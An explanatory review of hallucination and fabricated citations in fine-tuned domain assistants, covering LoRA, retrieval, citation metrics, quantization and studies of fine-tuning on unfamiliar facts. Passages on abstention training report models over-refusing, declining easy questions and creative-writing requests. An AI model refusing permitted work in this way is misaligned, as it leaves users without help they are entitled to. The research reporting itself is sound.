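# Hallucination and false citation in domain-specific language model assistants, and the effect of quantization

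## What domain assistants, false citations and quantization are

A domain assistant is a language model adapted to answer questions in one field, such as a hospital's drug guidelines or the manuals of one software product. Organizations build one by training an existing model further on text from the field, connecting it to a searchable collection of documents, or both. Many then compress the model by quantization, which stores its numbers with fewer bits, so that it can run on a single graphics card or a laptop. One motive is cost, and Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) give privacy as another in *AWQ*, since a model on local hardware sends no questions to an outside server.

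Language models hallucinate, which means they state as fact things that are false or that no available source supports. False citations are a particularly awkward kind of hallucination because careful readers use citations to catch the others. Researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning, citation and quantization separately, and almost nobody has measured the citations of a single fine-tuned assistant at several levels of compression.

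### Fitting a model to one field

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one, often the most likely, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model generates references the same way, producing a surname, then a year, then the pieces of a title, without looking the work up. *GhostCite* (2026), an analysis of invented references in the scientific literature, attributes their convincing look to the rigid templates of academic references, which a model can imitate whether or not the work exists.

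The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training sets. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for an assistant usually questions paired with answers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write its objective as

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\Phi$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a question, $y$ for the example answer and $y_t$ for its token number $t$. In words: adjust the weights until each token of the example answer is as probable as possible, given the question and the tokens before it. The sum rewards likeness to the examples and has no term for truth. If every example is confident and ends in a reference, training favors confident answers that end in references, and it may do so even for questions on which the weights hold little information. A set of examples without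 any abstentions (answers that decline, or admit that the answer is not known) gives the model no reason to abstain either.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight and leaves the organization with a complete second copy of the model. The method of Hu and colleagues, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, avoids this. A layer of the model multiplies its input $v$ by a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices beside it, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns, so that the layer computes

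$$h = W_0 v + BAv$$

For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and $r = 8$, the two thin matrices together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 GB to about 35 MB.

An organization can keep this small adapter in its own file or add $BA$ into $W_0$ and store the merged matrix. Quantizing the merged matrix also rounds the small changes that fine-tuning made. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) instead rounds the frozen model to 4 bits first and then trains a 16-bit adapter on top of it, which cuts the memory for fine-tuning a 65-billion-weight model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB. A "4-bit assistant" may therefore be a model fine-tuned at 16 bits and rounded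 afterwards, or a rounded model with an unrounded adapter, and a result for one may not hold for the other.

Retrieval can leave the weights alone and change the input. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a document collection and places the passages it finds in the model's input before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. Their system converts the question and every passage into a vector, a list of numbers, and takes the passages whose vectors have the largest inner product with the question's vector. It then joins question and passage into one input. Each new token depends on the question, the passage and the tokens already written:

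$$p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

with $z$ for the passage. Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the text generator together. A simpler design does without that training: Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, put numbered passages in front of an existing model and instruct it to cite them by number.

The retrieved passage shifts the probabilities, but the model can still give an answer that the passage does not contain. Lewis and colleagues count this as a strength, because their model can sometimes answer correctly from its weights when no retrieved passage holds the answer. In an assistant that has to cite its passages, this ability is a hazard, because the assistant may take an answer from its weights and still put a passage number next to it.

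An internal citation is a source that the model names from memory, with no document supplied, so the cited work may not exist. An external citation names one of the documents retrieved for the question. That document is normally real, but it may not support the sentence that cites it.

### Four ways an answer can fail

The service manual for the Corvane P4, an invented pump, prescribes an oil change every 500 hours of running. A technician asks the manufacturer's assistant how often to change the oil. The table gives four bad answers, and the people and works in it are also invented.

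| Failure | Answer | Interval right? | Cited work exists? | Cited work gives the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Every 800 hours. | No | None cited | – |
| Fabricated citation | Every 500 hours (Brandt and Orla, *Lubrication Intervals for Small Pumps*, 2018). | Yes | No | – |
| Misattribution | Every 800 hours (Lindqvist, *Seal Wear in Small Pumps*, 2016). | No | Yes | No |
| True answer, unsupported by its source | Every 500 hours (*P4 Installation Guide*). | Yes | Yes | No |

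Lindqvist's article is about seals and doesn't mention oil. The installation guide covers mounting and wiring. The answer that cites the guide is strictly a misattribution too, because a misattribution is any reference to a real work that doesn't support the statement attached to it, even if the statement is true. It has its own row because checking the figure doesn't reveal the error. An experienced technician sees "500 hours", knows it is right and moves on. People find the error only when they open the guide, or when the manufacturer changes the interval and they can't find the new figure by following the citation.

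An answer can also be false when its citation is correct. Suppose the search finds the right manual, but in a printing that has "5,000 hours" as a typo, and the assistant repeats that figure and cites the page. The answer is still faithful, which is the usual term for an answer that the documents given to the model support, whether or not it is true.

Fabricated citations seldom look odd. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), a study of four models, describes real-sounding surnames from the right field recombined into author lists that belong to no paper, well-known journals or conferences paired with titles they never published, and titles that nearly paraphrase a real one. Each part of the citation is plausible by itself, and only the combination is false. In the pump example, Brandt and Orla could both be the names of respected engineers who never wrote a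 paper together.

Fabrication is less clearly defined than it looks in the table. A reference may point to a real paper but get its year, authors or identifier wrong. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats these errors separately from invented papers. Ansari's scheme, as summarized in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), sorts fabricated citations into five kinds, one of which is "partial attribute corruption". A wrong year may therefore count as a fabrication in one study and as a lesser error in another, so a fabrication rate means little unless the reader knows which definition the study used.

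A cited paper may exist but not support the claim it is cited for. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) treats locating a source and attributing it as distinct capabilities, and warns that a reference to a real paper still needs checking before use. Attribution accuracy here means how often the sources a model names both exist and support what it states. Measuring it therefore takes two tests, but many studies test only whether the sources exist.

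### Citation precision and recall

When the cited documents are available, citation recall and citation precision measure how well they support an answer. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define recall as the share of statements that their citations fully support, and precision as the share of citations that support their statement. They treat each sentence as one statement and expect a source for every sentence about the outside world, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic".

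They count a sentence as supported if an ordinary listener would agree to it with the words "According to cited webpages" placed in front. A false sentence can therefore pass if the cited webpages contain the same error.

Suppose the pump assistant now gives a longer answer, with three sentences and four citations:

1. Change the oil every 500 hours (service manual).
2. Use grade 46 oil, two litres at each change (service manual; data sheet).
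3. Replace the seals every two years (installation guide).

The manual fully supports the sentence on the interval. For the sentence on grade and quantity, the manual gives only the grade and the data sheet gives only the quantity, but together they fully support it. The installation guide contains nothing about seals. Two of the three sentences have full support, so recall is 67%.

To calculate precision, Liu and colleagues count a partly supporting citation when the sentence's citations together support everything in it and none does so alone. The manual and the data sheet both count under this rule, so three of the four citations are good and precision is 75%. The harmonic mean of precision and recall, which Liu and colleagues call citation $F_1$, is 0.71.

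If the assistant had not cited anything for the sentence about seals, recall would have stayed at 67% and precision would have risen to 100%. An assistant can therefore raise its precision by citing less, or its recall by citing more. Liu and colleagues give the extreme example of an answer that cites every page on the internet after every sentence.

Human judges are slow and expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead use a second model, trained to tell whether one text entails another. To measure recall, they join all the passages cited for a sentence and give them to that model. Their rule for precision resembles the one above but penalizes redundant citations more. A citation fails if it does not support the sentence alone and the remaining citations still support the sentence without it.

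If the example's sentence on grade and quantity also cited a parts list that repeats the oil grade, the answer would have five citations. Liu and colleagues' rule would accept all three citations on that sentence, and precision for the whole answer would be 4/5. Under Gao and colleagues' rule, the manual and the parts list would both fail because each could replace the other, and precision would drop to 2/5. Precision scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same counting rule.

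Gao and colleagues also score correctness separately, by comparing the answer with a reference answer. Otherwise, a system could score very well by copying the top search result and citing it, even if the text didn't answer the question.

### Rounding the weights

Developers commonly store a model's weights as 16-bit numbers. Weight quantization replaces each weight with one of a small set of levels. If the largest magnitude in a group of weights is 0.07, a signed 4-bit code with levels from −7 to 7 has a step of 0.07/7 = 0.01. An 8-bit code with levels from −127 to 127, the range Dettmers and colleagues use in their illustration, has a step of 0.07/127, or about 0.00055. To quantize a weight, the software divides it by the step and rounds to the nearest whole number. To use the weight again, it multiplies that whole number by the step.

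| Original weight | 4-bit level | Value restored from 4 bits | 8-bit level | Value restored from 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0234 | 2 | 0.02 | 42 | 0.02315 |
| −0.0487 | −5 | −0.05 | −88 | −0.04850 |
| 0.0031 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.00331 |

All three weights are almost unchanged at 8 bits, but the smallest rounds to zero at 4 bits. Conventions for calculating the step size vary slightly. The formula that Lin and colleagues give divides the largest magnitude by 8 at 4 bits, which gives a step of 0.00875.

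A single large weight can make the rounding too coarse for the rest of its group. If the largest magnitude were 0.7 instead of 0.07, the 4-bit step would be 0.1 and all three weights in the table would round to zero. Quantization programs therefore split the weights into small blocks, often of 32 or 64, and store a separate scale (the step size or its inverse) for each block.

The errors slightly change every layer's output, and so the probabilities of the next token. The text stays the same where one token is far more likely than the rest, but where two are close, the model may choose the other one and build the rest of the answer on it. References seem vulnerable in theory, because one wrong token in a surname or year is enough to spoil them, but we can't work out how often this happens from the arithmetic alone.

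Quantization shrinks a model with 7 billion weights from 14 GB at 16 bits per weight to 7 GB at 8 bits or 3.5 GB at 4 bits, plus the scales. One 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, or about 0.44 GB for this model. Dettmers and colleagues reduce this to 0.127 bits per weight by quantizing the scales as well.

Labels such as "4-bit" are therefore approximate. llama.cpp is a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers, and the documentation for its conversion tool, *quantize*, lists actual sizes for Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. The 8-bit format Q8_0 uses 8.50 bits per weight. The popular 4-bit format Q4_K_M uses 4.89, partly because the tool keeps some matrices above 4 bits by default.

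Quantization methods differ in how they place the levels and how they handle the errors. Round-to-nearest, the procedure in the table, does not correct the errors afterwards.

GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a layer's weights in turn. After each rounding, it adjusts the remaining weights so that the layer's output changes as little as possible on calibration data, a small sample of text run through the model. For example, suppose two weights, 0.0234 and 0.0031, always receive equal inputs and must be rounded to the nearest 0.01. GPTQ would round 0.0234 to 0.02 and add the lost 0.0034 to the other weight, making it 0.0065. That weight would then round to 0.01 instead of zero, reducing the error in the pair's sum from 0.0065 to 0.0035.

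Lin and colleagues' method, AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization), uses calibration data to find the weights applied to the largest inputs. It multiplies those weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. For example, if the factor is 2, a weight of 0.0234 becomes 0.0468, which rounds to 0.05 and is equivalent to 0.025 after the division. The error is 0.0016, compared with 0.0034 from plain rounding. Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ's adjustments may fit the calibration text too closely and distort the model on other material. This concern is relevant to a domain assistant if the calibration text comes from outside its field.

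NF4, the 4-bit format of QLoRA, spaces its 16 levels unevenly, closer together near zero where most weights lie, so each level should receive about the same number of weights. Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022) specified FP8, a family of 8-bit floating-point formats, in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*. In the version they recommend for weights, neighboring levels are 1/512 apart near zero and 32 apart near the maximum of 448. A scaling factor fits the weights to that range.

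*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) explains the abbreviations in the names of llama.cpp formats. In Q4_K_M, the 4 is the nominal number of bits. K marks a scheme that divides super-blocks of 256 weights into smaller groups, each with its own scale, and M means medium, between small (S) and large (L). The older Q4_0 and Q8_0 formats use plain blocks of 32 weights with one scale each.

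All of these methods compress the weights, but some set-ups also round the activations, which are the values a model computes while it runs. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) uses W4A16 to mean 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, as in its 4-bit GPTQ, AWQ and NF4 models, and W8A8 to mean 8 bits for both, as in its FP8 models. This notation doesn't include the precision of the key-value (KV) cache, which is separate. The cache stores intermediate values so that a model doesn't have to process the same text twice.

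## A software-documentation assistant that guesses at new questions

### The Lamini experiment

Organizations that want a domain assistant often start with a small open model and whatever questions and answers they already have. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal, S and colleagues (2026) built an assistant this way and tested what it had learned. It answered questions about the documentation for Lamini, a software library for training language models. They chose Lamini because it was fairly new, so its function names were probably not in the base model's original training text.

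Porwal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta released in 2023, using a dataset of 1,260 question-answer pairs. They used 4-bit QLoRA with a rank-64 adapter that amounted to 1.16% of the model's parameters, and trained for four epochs, or complete passes through the examples.

OpenAI's GPT-4 graded the assistant's answers to the test questions against reference answers. It rated 43.88% as correct, 37.75% as correct with extra details, and 18.36% as wrong, a category that included partly right answers. (These percentages match 43, 37 and 18 answers out of 98, although the paper gives the size of the test subset as 140.) The assistant's answers averaged 86.1 words, compared with 47.6 for the reference answers, and 18.4% of the assistant's answers were longer than any reference answer, the limit being 123 words.

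GPT-4 only compared texts and did not look up what the assistant had added, so its grades don't show whether the extra details were hallucinations. In the example that Porwal and colleagues print, the assistant correctly answers that users can fine-tune Lamini's models on their own data. It then adds that fine-tuning may take a lot of GPU power, which is true of fine-tuning in general. GPT-4 might have given the same grade if the assistant had added an invented parameter instead.

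The test questions were also very close to the training questions. On a similarity scale where 1 means two sentences have the same vector, the test questions averaged 0.89 against their nearest training questions. The 82% of answers that were at least basically right therefore mainly show that the assistant could repeat its training material.

To test recall, Porwal and colleagues had GPT-4 merge pairs of test questions into 38 harder ones. The assistant answered 18 correctly, 11 correctly with extra details and 9 wrongly. It gave one of the wrong answers to a question about whether Lamini could process audio and video. The assistant answered yes and added that Lamini's engine could train on text, audio and video. According to the reference answer, Lamini is not designed for video processing.

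The assistant did much worse on the third test. Porwal and colleagues chose 39 Lamini functions and parameters from the dataset. Of these, 23 had names that showed their purpose, such as `add_data` and `cancel_job`, and 16 had less helpful names, such as `test_cache` and `improve`. An item moved to the next task only if the assistant passed the current one, and the table gives the number of items that passed each task.

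| Task | Self-explanatory names (23) | Other names (16) |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the function | 20 | 3 |
| Name the function that does a given job | 9 | 0 |
| Pick its name from a list with four similar ones | 1 | 0 |
| Compare it with a counterpart on another platform | 0 | 0 |

A model that knows nothing about Lamini can usually guess correctly what `add_data` does from its name. The list of similar names removes that help, because every name on it sounds suitable. Of the nine functions that reached this test, the assistant was right for one, while random picks from five names would have been right for about two. The zero in the last row is weaker evidence, because only `filter_fn` was left to test. The assistant agreed that this function and its counterpart both filter data, then denied that they were at all similar.

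The experiment has serious gaps. Porwal and colleagues report no scores for Llama 2 before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how many of the errors fine-tuning caused. They also trained no 16-bit version, so we can't tell what 4-bit rounding contributed. They used the smallest Llama 2 model, and their paper, which appeared in 2026, cites nothing later than 2023. They did not grade citations. The experiment does show that the assistant wrote fluently about functions it could not tell apart, and that a user would have had trouble noticing the confusion.

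### Where the guesses come from

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation. They call a training example unfamiliar if answering it takes knowledge that the base model lacks. Since the model can't work out the answer during fine-tuning, it can only learn what answers to such questions tend to look like. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess", and define it as

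$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i,\, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $s_i$ is the target answer to question $x_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, which is lower when the target is more probable. The guess $P$ is the same distribution over answers for every question.

Suppose a model is trained on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D, and that the right answer is B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the four letters, its loss on each unfamiliar question is $-\ln 0.25 = 1.39$. If it puts half on B and half on C, the loss falls to $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$. Training favors this change even though the model still can't tell which questions have the answer B and which have C. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that a fine-tuned model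 defaults to the same guess when a user asks it something unfamiliar.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B, which is from the same model family as the Lamini assistant. They trained one model on a multiple-choice set in which the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, and another on a version in which half of those answers were B and half were C. The two models behaved alike on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

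The experiment with trivia questions is closer to an assistant's work. Kang and colleagues measured each question's familiarity by sampling 12 answers from the base model and counting the wrong ones, and then trained three models. The first learned the true answer to every question and gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. For the second, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and it abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third, a control, was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but on randomly chosen questions, and it abstained about equally often whether or not a question was familiar. Adding abstentions to the training data is therefore not enough unless they are for questions that the model can't answer.

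Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers, gave a similar result. Kang and colleagues awarded 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed, since a guess could never score lower. When abstaining scored 0, the model abstained on unfamiliar questions. An answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$ points on average, so under this second rule answering scores better than abstaining only when $p$ is above 0.6.

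Almost every Lamini function was presumably unfamiliar to Llama 2, and the training answers explained them all confidently. By Kang and colleagues' explanation, the assistant would have learned to produce text that resembles Lamini documentation whenever it lacked the relevant information. The false answer about video is consistent with this, although the paper doesn't report how many training questions of the form "Can Lamini do this?" had the answer yes. Kang and colleagues did not study references, but the same reasoning would also apply to training answers that end with a reference.

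### What learning new facts does to old ones

Kang and colleagues looked at questions that the base model could not answer. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how fine-tuning on new facts affects questions the model could already answer. They took short factual questions from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded a company. For each question, they collected 17 answers from Google's PaLM 2-S to each of ten different prompts, and classed the fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

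The model picked up unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on other questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had fitted most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown examples did almost no harm. With longer training the model did fit them, and its accuracy elsewhere fell. Gekhman and colleagues summarize the relation in a regression,

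$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

where $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has fitted, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. By this formula, fitting the unknown half of a half-and-half set costs about 4 points. Measured accuracy for such a set fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Training only on unknown facts was far worse: accuracy on questions that the base model had answered reliably dropped from 95.6% to 55.8% between those two points.

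Stopping fine-tuning early protects what the model could already do, but leaves it without most of the new material that fine-tuning was meant to teach. This may have happened to the Lamini assistant, as four epochs over a small dataset could easily be too few to learn 39 functions. Training for longer might have taught it more of them but weakened its general knowledge.

Later experiments have confirmed the damage on newer models, but researchers disagree about the cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts left out of training peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

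Kaplan and colleagues argue that the main cause is interference between similar names. Gekhman and colleagues had suggested instead that the model learns a habit of answering without any basis in what it knows. Kaplan's team taught models the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names like "Bergadena", assembled from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random labels like "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names were realistic and by at most 4 when they were random labels. With 10,000 places and names of intermediate realism, the loss rose step by step from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like real ones. The models in each comparison learned the same number of new facts, so a general habit of guessing should have harmed them equally.

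The argument is good but not conclusive, because a model could perhaps learn to guess only about odd-looking labels. It also doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues' result. Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model got right before fine-tuning, whereas Kang and colleagues' unfamiliar questions were ones the model had never been able to answer. Both kinds of error could occur in the same assistant. Lamini's `add_data` and `cancel_job` resemble names in many other libraries, so if interference works for software as it does for cities, learning them might also corrupt answers about those libraries.

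Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with four attributes each, including a birth year and a university. They then trained a model on data in which one attribute was wholly new to it and the other three were familiar. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people whose details the model had learned beforehand, and it also fell on unrelated questions drawn from Wikidata. Keeping some familiar examples of the same attribute in the training set considerably reduced these losses. A company's own product documentation may be close to the worst case, since it can consist entirely of unfamiliar facts of one type.

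Two proposed remedies are fairly simple. Dang and colleagues added a small number of known facts near the end of training, which recovered much of the lost accuracy. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, in which they saved a copy of the model after one epoch and penalized later versions for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. The drop in accuracy on old facts shrank from 15 points to about 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. LoRA, the usual choice for a domain assistant, did not solve the problem. Accuracy on old facts stayed between 78% and 84% with LoRA and the other methods that restrict the weights directly, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

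The findings above concern short answers with one fact each, but Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied long answers in *Stick to What You Know*. They split the training answers into single claims and checked whether the base model, Qwen 3 4B, could consistently recall each one. They built three training sets with the same questions and the same number of refusals, varying only which claims the answers kept. They then asked the trained models for 500 short biographies. Sources supported 51.8% of the model's claims when it was trained only on known claims, 39.5% when half of the training claims were unknown, and 39.1% when all of them were unknown.

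The harm did not grow in a straight line, whereas it had for Gekhman and colleagues. A half-unknown set was already about as bad as a wholly unknown one. All three sets contained 302 refusals, yet the first model declined 214 of the biographies and the others only 13 and 4. Kang and colleagues' random control suggests that the others refused less because the mixed sets also contained confident claims where the base model had no knowledge, so refusing was no longer the consistent response to a gap.

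### Obscure items and invented ones

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that models tended to answer wrongly about obscure real items and were more likely to abstain on invented ones. An assistant that guesses when a question is unfamiliar might be expected to do worse on the invented items. The finding comes from a side experiment to a larger benchmark, with 350 short questions in seven groups of 50. Four of the groups covered real but little-known artworks, invented artworks, real papers with fewer than 50 citations, and invented papers, using the same question templates for real and invented items.

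Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real one often leaves a little. The obscure title puts the model in what they call a "dangerous middle zone", where it has just enough information to make a guess worthwhile. This remains a hypothesis, since only the companies can search the training data of most of these models. The models were also large, general-purpose ones from 2025, such as GPT-5.2, rather than small assistants tuned to one field. Still, the Lamini results are similar, in that the assistant gave believable descriptions of functions with familiar-sounding names but could not pick them out of a list.

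A real item may also be missing from an assistant's sources because it is too recent. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) presents a benchmark based on the game Minecraft, whose publisher keeps adding features. Thakur and colleagues gave models a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki and asked 300 questions about later additions. One question concerned copper horse armor, which gives 4 armor points. Llama 3.3 70B, without the wiki, answered 8. Qwen3 32B had wiki passages listing other kinds of horse armor, and answered that copper was "not a recognized item in the game" and would give 0 points. Of the three answers printed in the paper, only the one from Gemma 4 31B stated that the passages did not cover the item.

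Qwen3's answer shows how tests with invented items can mislead. A model that rejects every name it doesn't recognize will look careful on these tests, but it will also confidently reject real names that are new. Thakur and colleagues therefore count such denials separately from abstentions. Each of their questions included a short, familiar scene from ordinary play, and all ten models they tested abstained more often when the scene was removed.

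For a documentation assistant, this suggests that the riskiest questions are those just outside the training material. A user might mention three well-documented functions and then ask about a fourth that came out last month, or about an option that the manual names once and never explains. Someone who tests the assistant with an absurd question and gets a sensible refusal learns little about how it will handle questions like these.

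### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Relabeling unfamiliar examples, as Kang and colleagues propose, prevents many wrong answers but also loses some correct ones. Gekhman and colleagues tried it on their half-known, half-unknown training set, replacing every unknown answer with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the model trained without relabeling answered all of them and got 43.0% right. Relabeling therefore reduced correct answers from 43.0% to 36.3% of all questions, and wrong answers from 57.0% to 22.4%. On balance, about five in six of the abstentions replaced a wrong answer. The relabeled model's accuracy on the questions it answered had not fallen after 50 epochs of training, so relabeling also reduced the damage from long training.

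A cruder version of this approach left most questions unanswered. In *Honest AI* (2024), Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama-2-7B-chat as Porwal and colleagues, also with 4-bit QLoRA and a rank of 64, for a competition that deducted points for wrong answers. Without checking what the model knew, they kept the training answers to comparisons, yes-or-no questions and questions with a false premise, and changed all the rest to "i don't know". On 323 competition questions, the model gave an acceptable answer to 15.2%, a wrong one to 5.6% and no answer to 79.3%. It gave no answer even when asked to name a 2010 film directed by Christopher Nolan. The strategy won the category for false premises, but few organizations would pay for an assistant that answers so few questions.

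A blanket "I don't know" is too coarse for long answers, because a paragraph may contain one unknown detail among several known ones. Becker and colleagues' method, Recall Rewrite, removes only the claims that the base model can't recall and turns an answer into a refusal if too little is left. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, it raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 36.0% to 56.2%. It also raised the number of refusals from 4 to 252 out of 500 and cut the number of supported claims from 5,061 to 2,561. Most of the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinarily fine-tuned model had made things up. But the model also refused 30 of 541 requests in a test of following instructions, and most of those 30 were for creative writing.

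Kang and colleagues achieved a better trade-off with reinforcement learning. The model that scores the answers also guesses about unfamiliar facts, and may reward a false one. They trained this scoring model on Llama 2's own answers, in which unfamiliar claims are mostly false and so carry low scores. It then tended to give unfamiliar claims low scores too. After reinforcement learning, Llama 2 mostly left out details that it would have got wrong. The share of true facts in biographies rose from 47% with ordinary fine-tuning to 64%, and in plot summaries from 45% to 80%, while the number of true facts stayed the same or increased.

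There is less reason to expect abstention training to last or to carry over to a new field. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that such training can leave a model either too cautious or still hallucinating. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that learned abstention transfers poorly between domains and that later fine-tuning can erode it. Training for step-by-step reasoning seems to have this eroding effect. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarizes a benchmark of about 35,000 unanswerable questions on which reasoning training reduced abstention by 24%. The effect varies by model, however. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 abstained more in its reasoning mode, particularly on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. None of these experiments tested whether quantization changes how often a model abstains.

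Relabeling also works poorly for a company with a new product. By Gekhman and colleagues' test, nearly every fact about Lamini would have counted as unknown to Llama 2, so relabeling them all would have produced an assistant that declined to discuss Lamini. The company could instead keep the answers that its documentation supports and add questions that the documentation doesn't cover, with "I don't know" as the answer. But the model would then have to learn what the documentation covers, which differs from what the model knew before. Kang and colleagues' random control is a reason to doubt that this would work, because the labels in that control did not correspond to what the model knew, and neither did the model's abstentions.

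## Science-trained models compared with the general models they came from

The Lamini experiment had no scores for the model before fine-tuning, so it couldn't show what fine-tuning had changed. *Finetuning with Scientific Data Increases Hallucinations* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models trained further on scientific material with the general models they came from. It also checked whether the works each model cited exist. It did not vary the precision of the weights.

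In all seven pairs, the science-trained model had lower citation scores than the general model. The effects on the truth of the text were mostly smaller and depended on the model family.

### Paragraphs and references on 2,500 topics

The benchmark, SciFactCheck, has 500 prompts in each of five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioral sciences, and arts and humanities. Each prompt concerns one topic, such as flexible electronics or the gig economy. For the first four fields, Abu Ahmad and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract topics from survey papers with more than 100 citations, then reviewed the results by hand. For arts and humanities, they took articles from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

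Each model first wrote a 200-word paragraph on the topic. A second prompt requested references relevant to that paragraph and included two sample references to show the format. The references are internal citations because the models had no documents to consult. They apply to the whole paragraph, so readers can't tell which sentence each one should support.

The science-trained models come from four families. SciLitLLM1.5 is based on Qwen2.5, S1-Base on Qwen3, SciTulu on Tulu 2 and OpenScholar on Llama 3.1. SciLitLLM and S1-Base went through continued pretraining, in which the model keeps learning to predict the next token of raw text, as it did in its original training. S1-Base did this on 170 million scientific papers. SciTulu and OpenScholar were only fine-tuned on example tasks.

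Abu Ahmad and colleagues measured three types of error. One is the unverifiability error, a claim that trustworthy sources don't support. To find these, they split each paragraph into single claims and scored them with two programs. OpenFActScore retrieves passages from the survey paper that the topic came from and has a small model judge whether they support the claim. VeriScore does much the same with Google results.

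An overclaim overstates the certainty or scope of a finding. No program measures this directly, so they used two stand-ins, how certain the wording sounds and the probability the model assigned to its own words. The third type, attribution errors, includes both fabricated citations and misattributions, but their measure for it, CiteVal, detects only fabricated citations.

### How CiteVal scores a list of references

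Suppose a model lists $n$ references for a topic and $v$ of them exist. CiteVal combines two fractions,

$$P = \frac{v}{n}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{v}{M},\, 1\right), \qquad \text{CiteVal} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $M$ is the median number of references across all models and prompts, which was 5. If a model lists six references and three exist, $P$ is 0.5, $R$ is 0.6 and the score is about 0.55. These are not the citation precision and recall defined earlier, because they count works that exist and ignore what the works support.

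When at most five references are real, the formula simplifies to $2v/(n+5)$. A model that lists two references, both real, scores 4/7, or 0.57, while one that lists twelve, seven of them invented, scores 10/17, or 0.59. Most readers would much prefer the first list. A model that gives no references presumably scores zero, the same as one that invents five.

The program checks whether a cited work exists by searching CrossRef, a registry of publications and their digital object identifiers (DOIs), the permanent codes that publishers assign. If the reference includes a DOI, the program looks it up and compares the registered title with the cited one. It can also search for the cited title and take the closest of up to ten results. The work counts as existing if either method finds a title at least 90% similar to the cited one.

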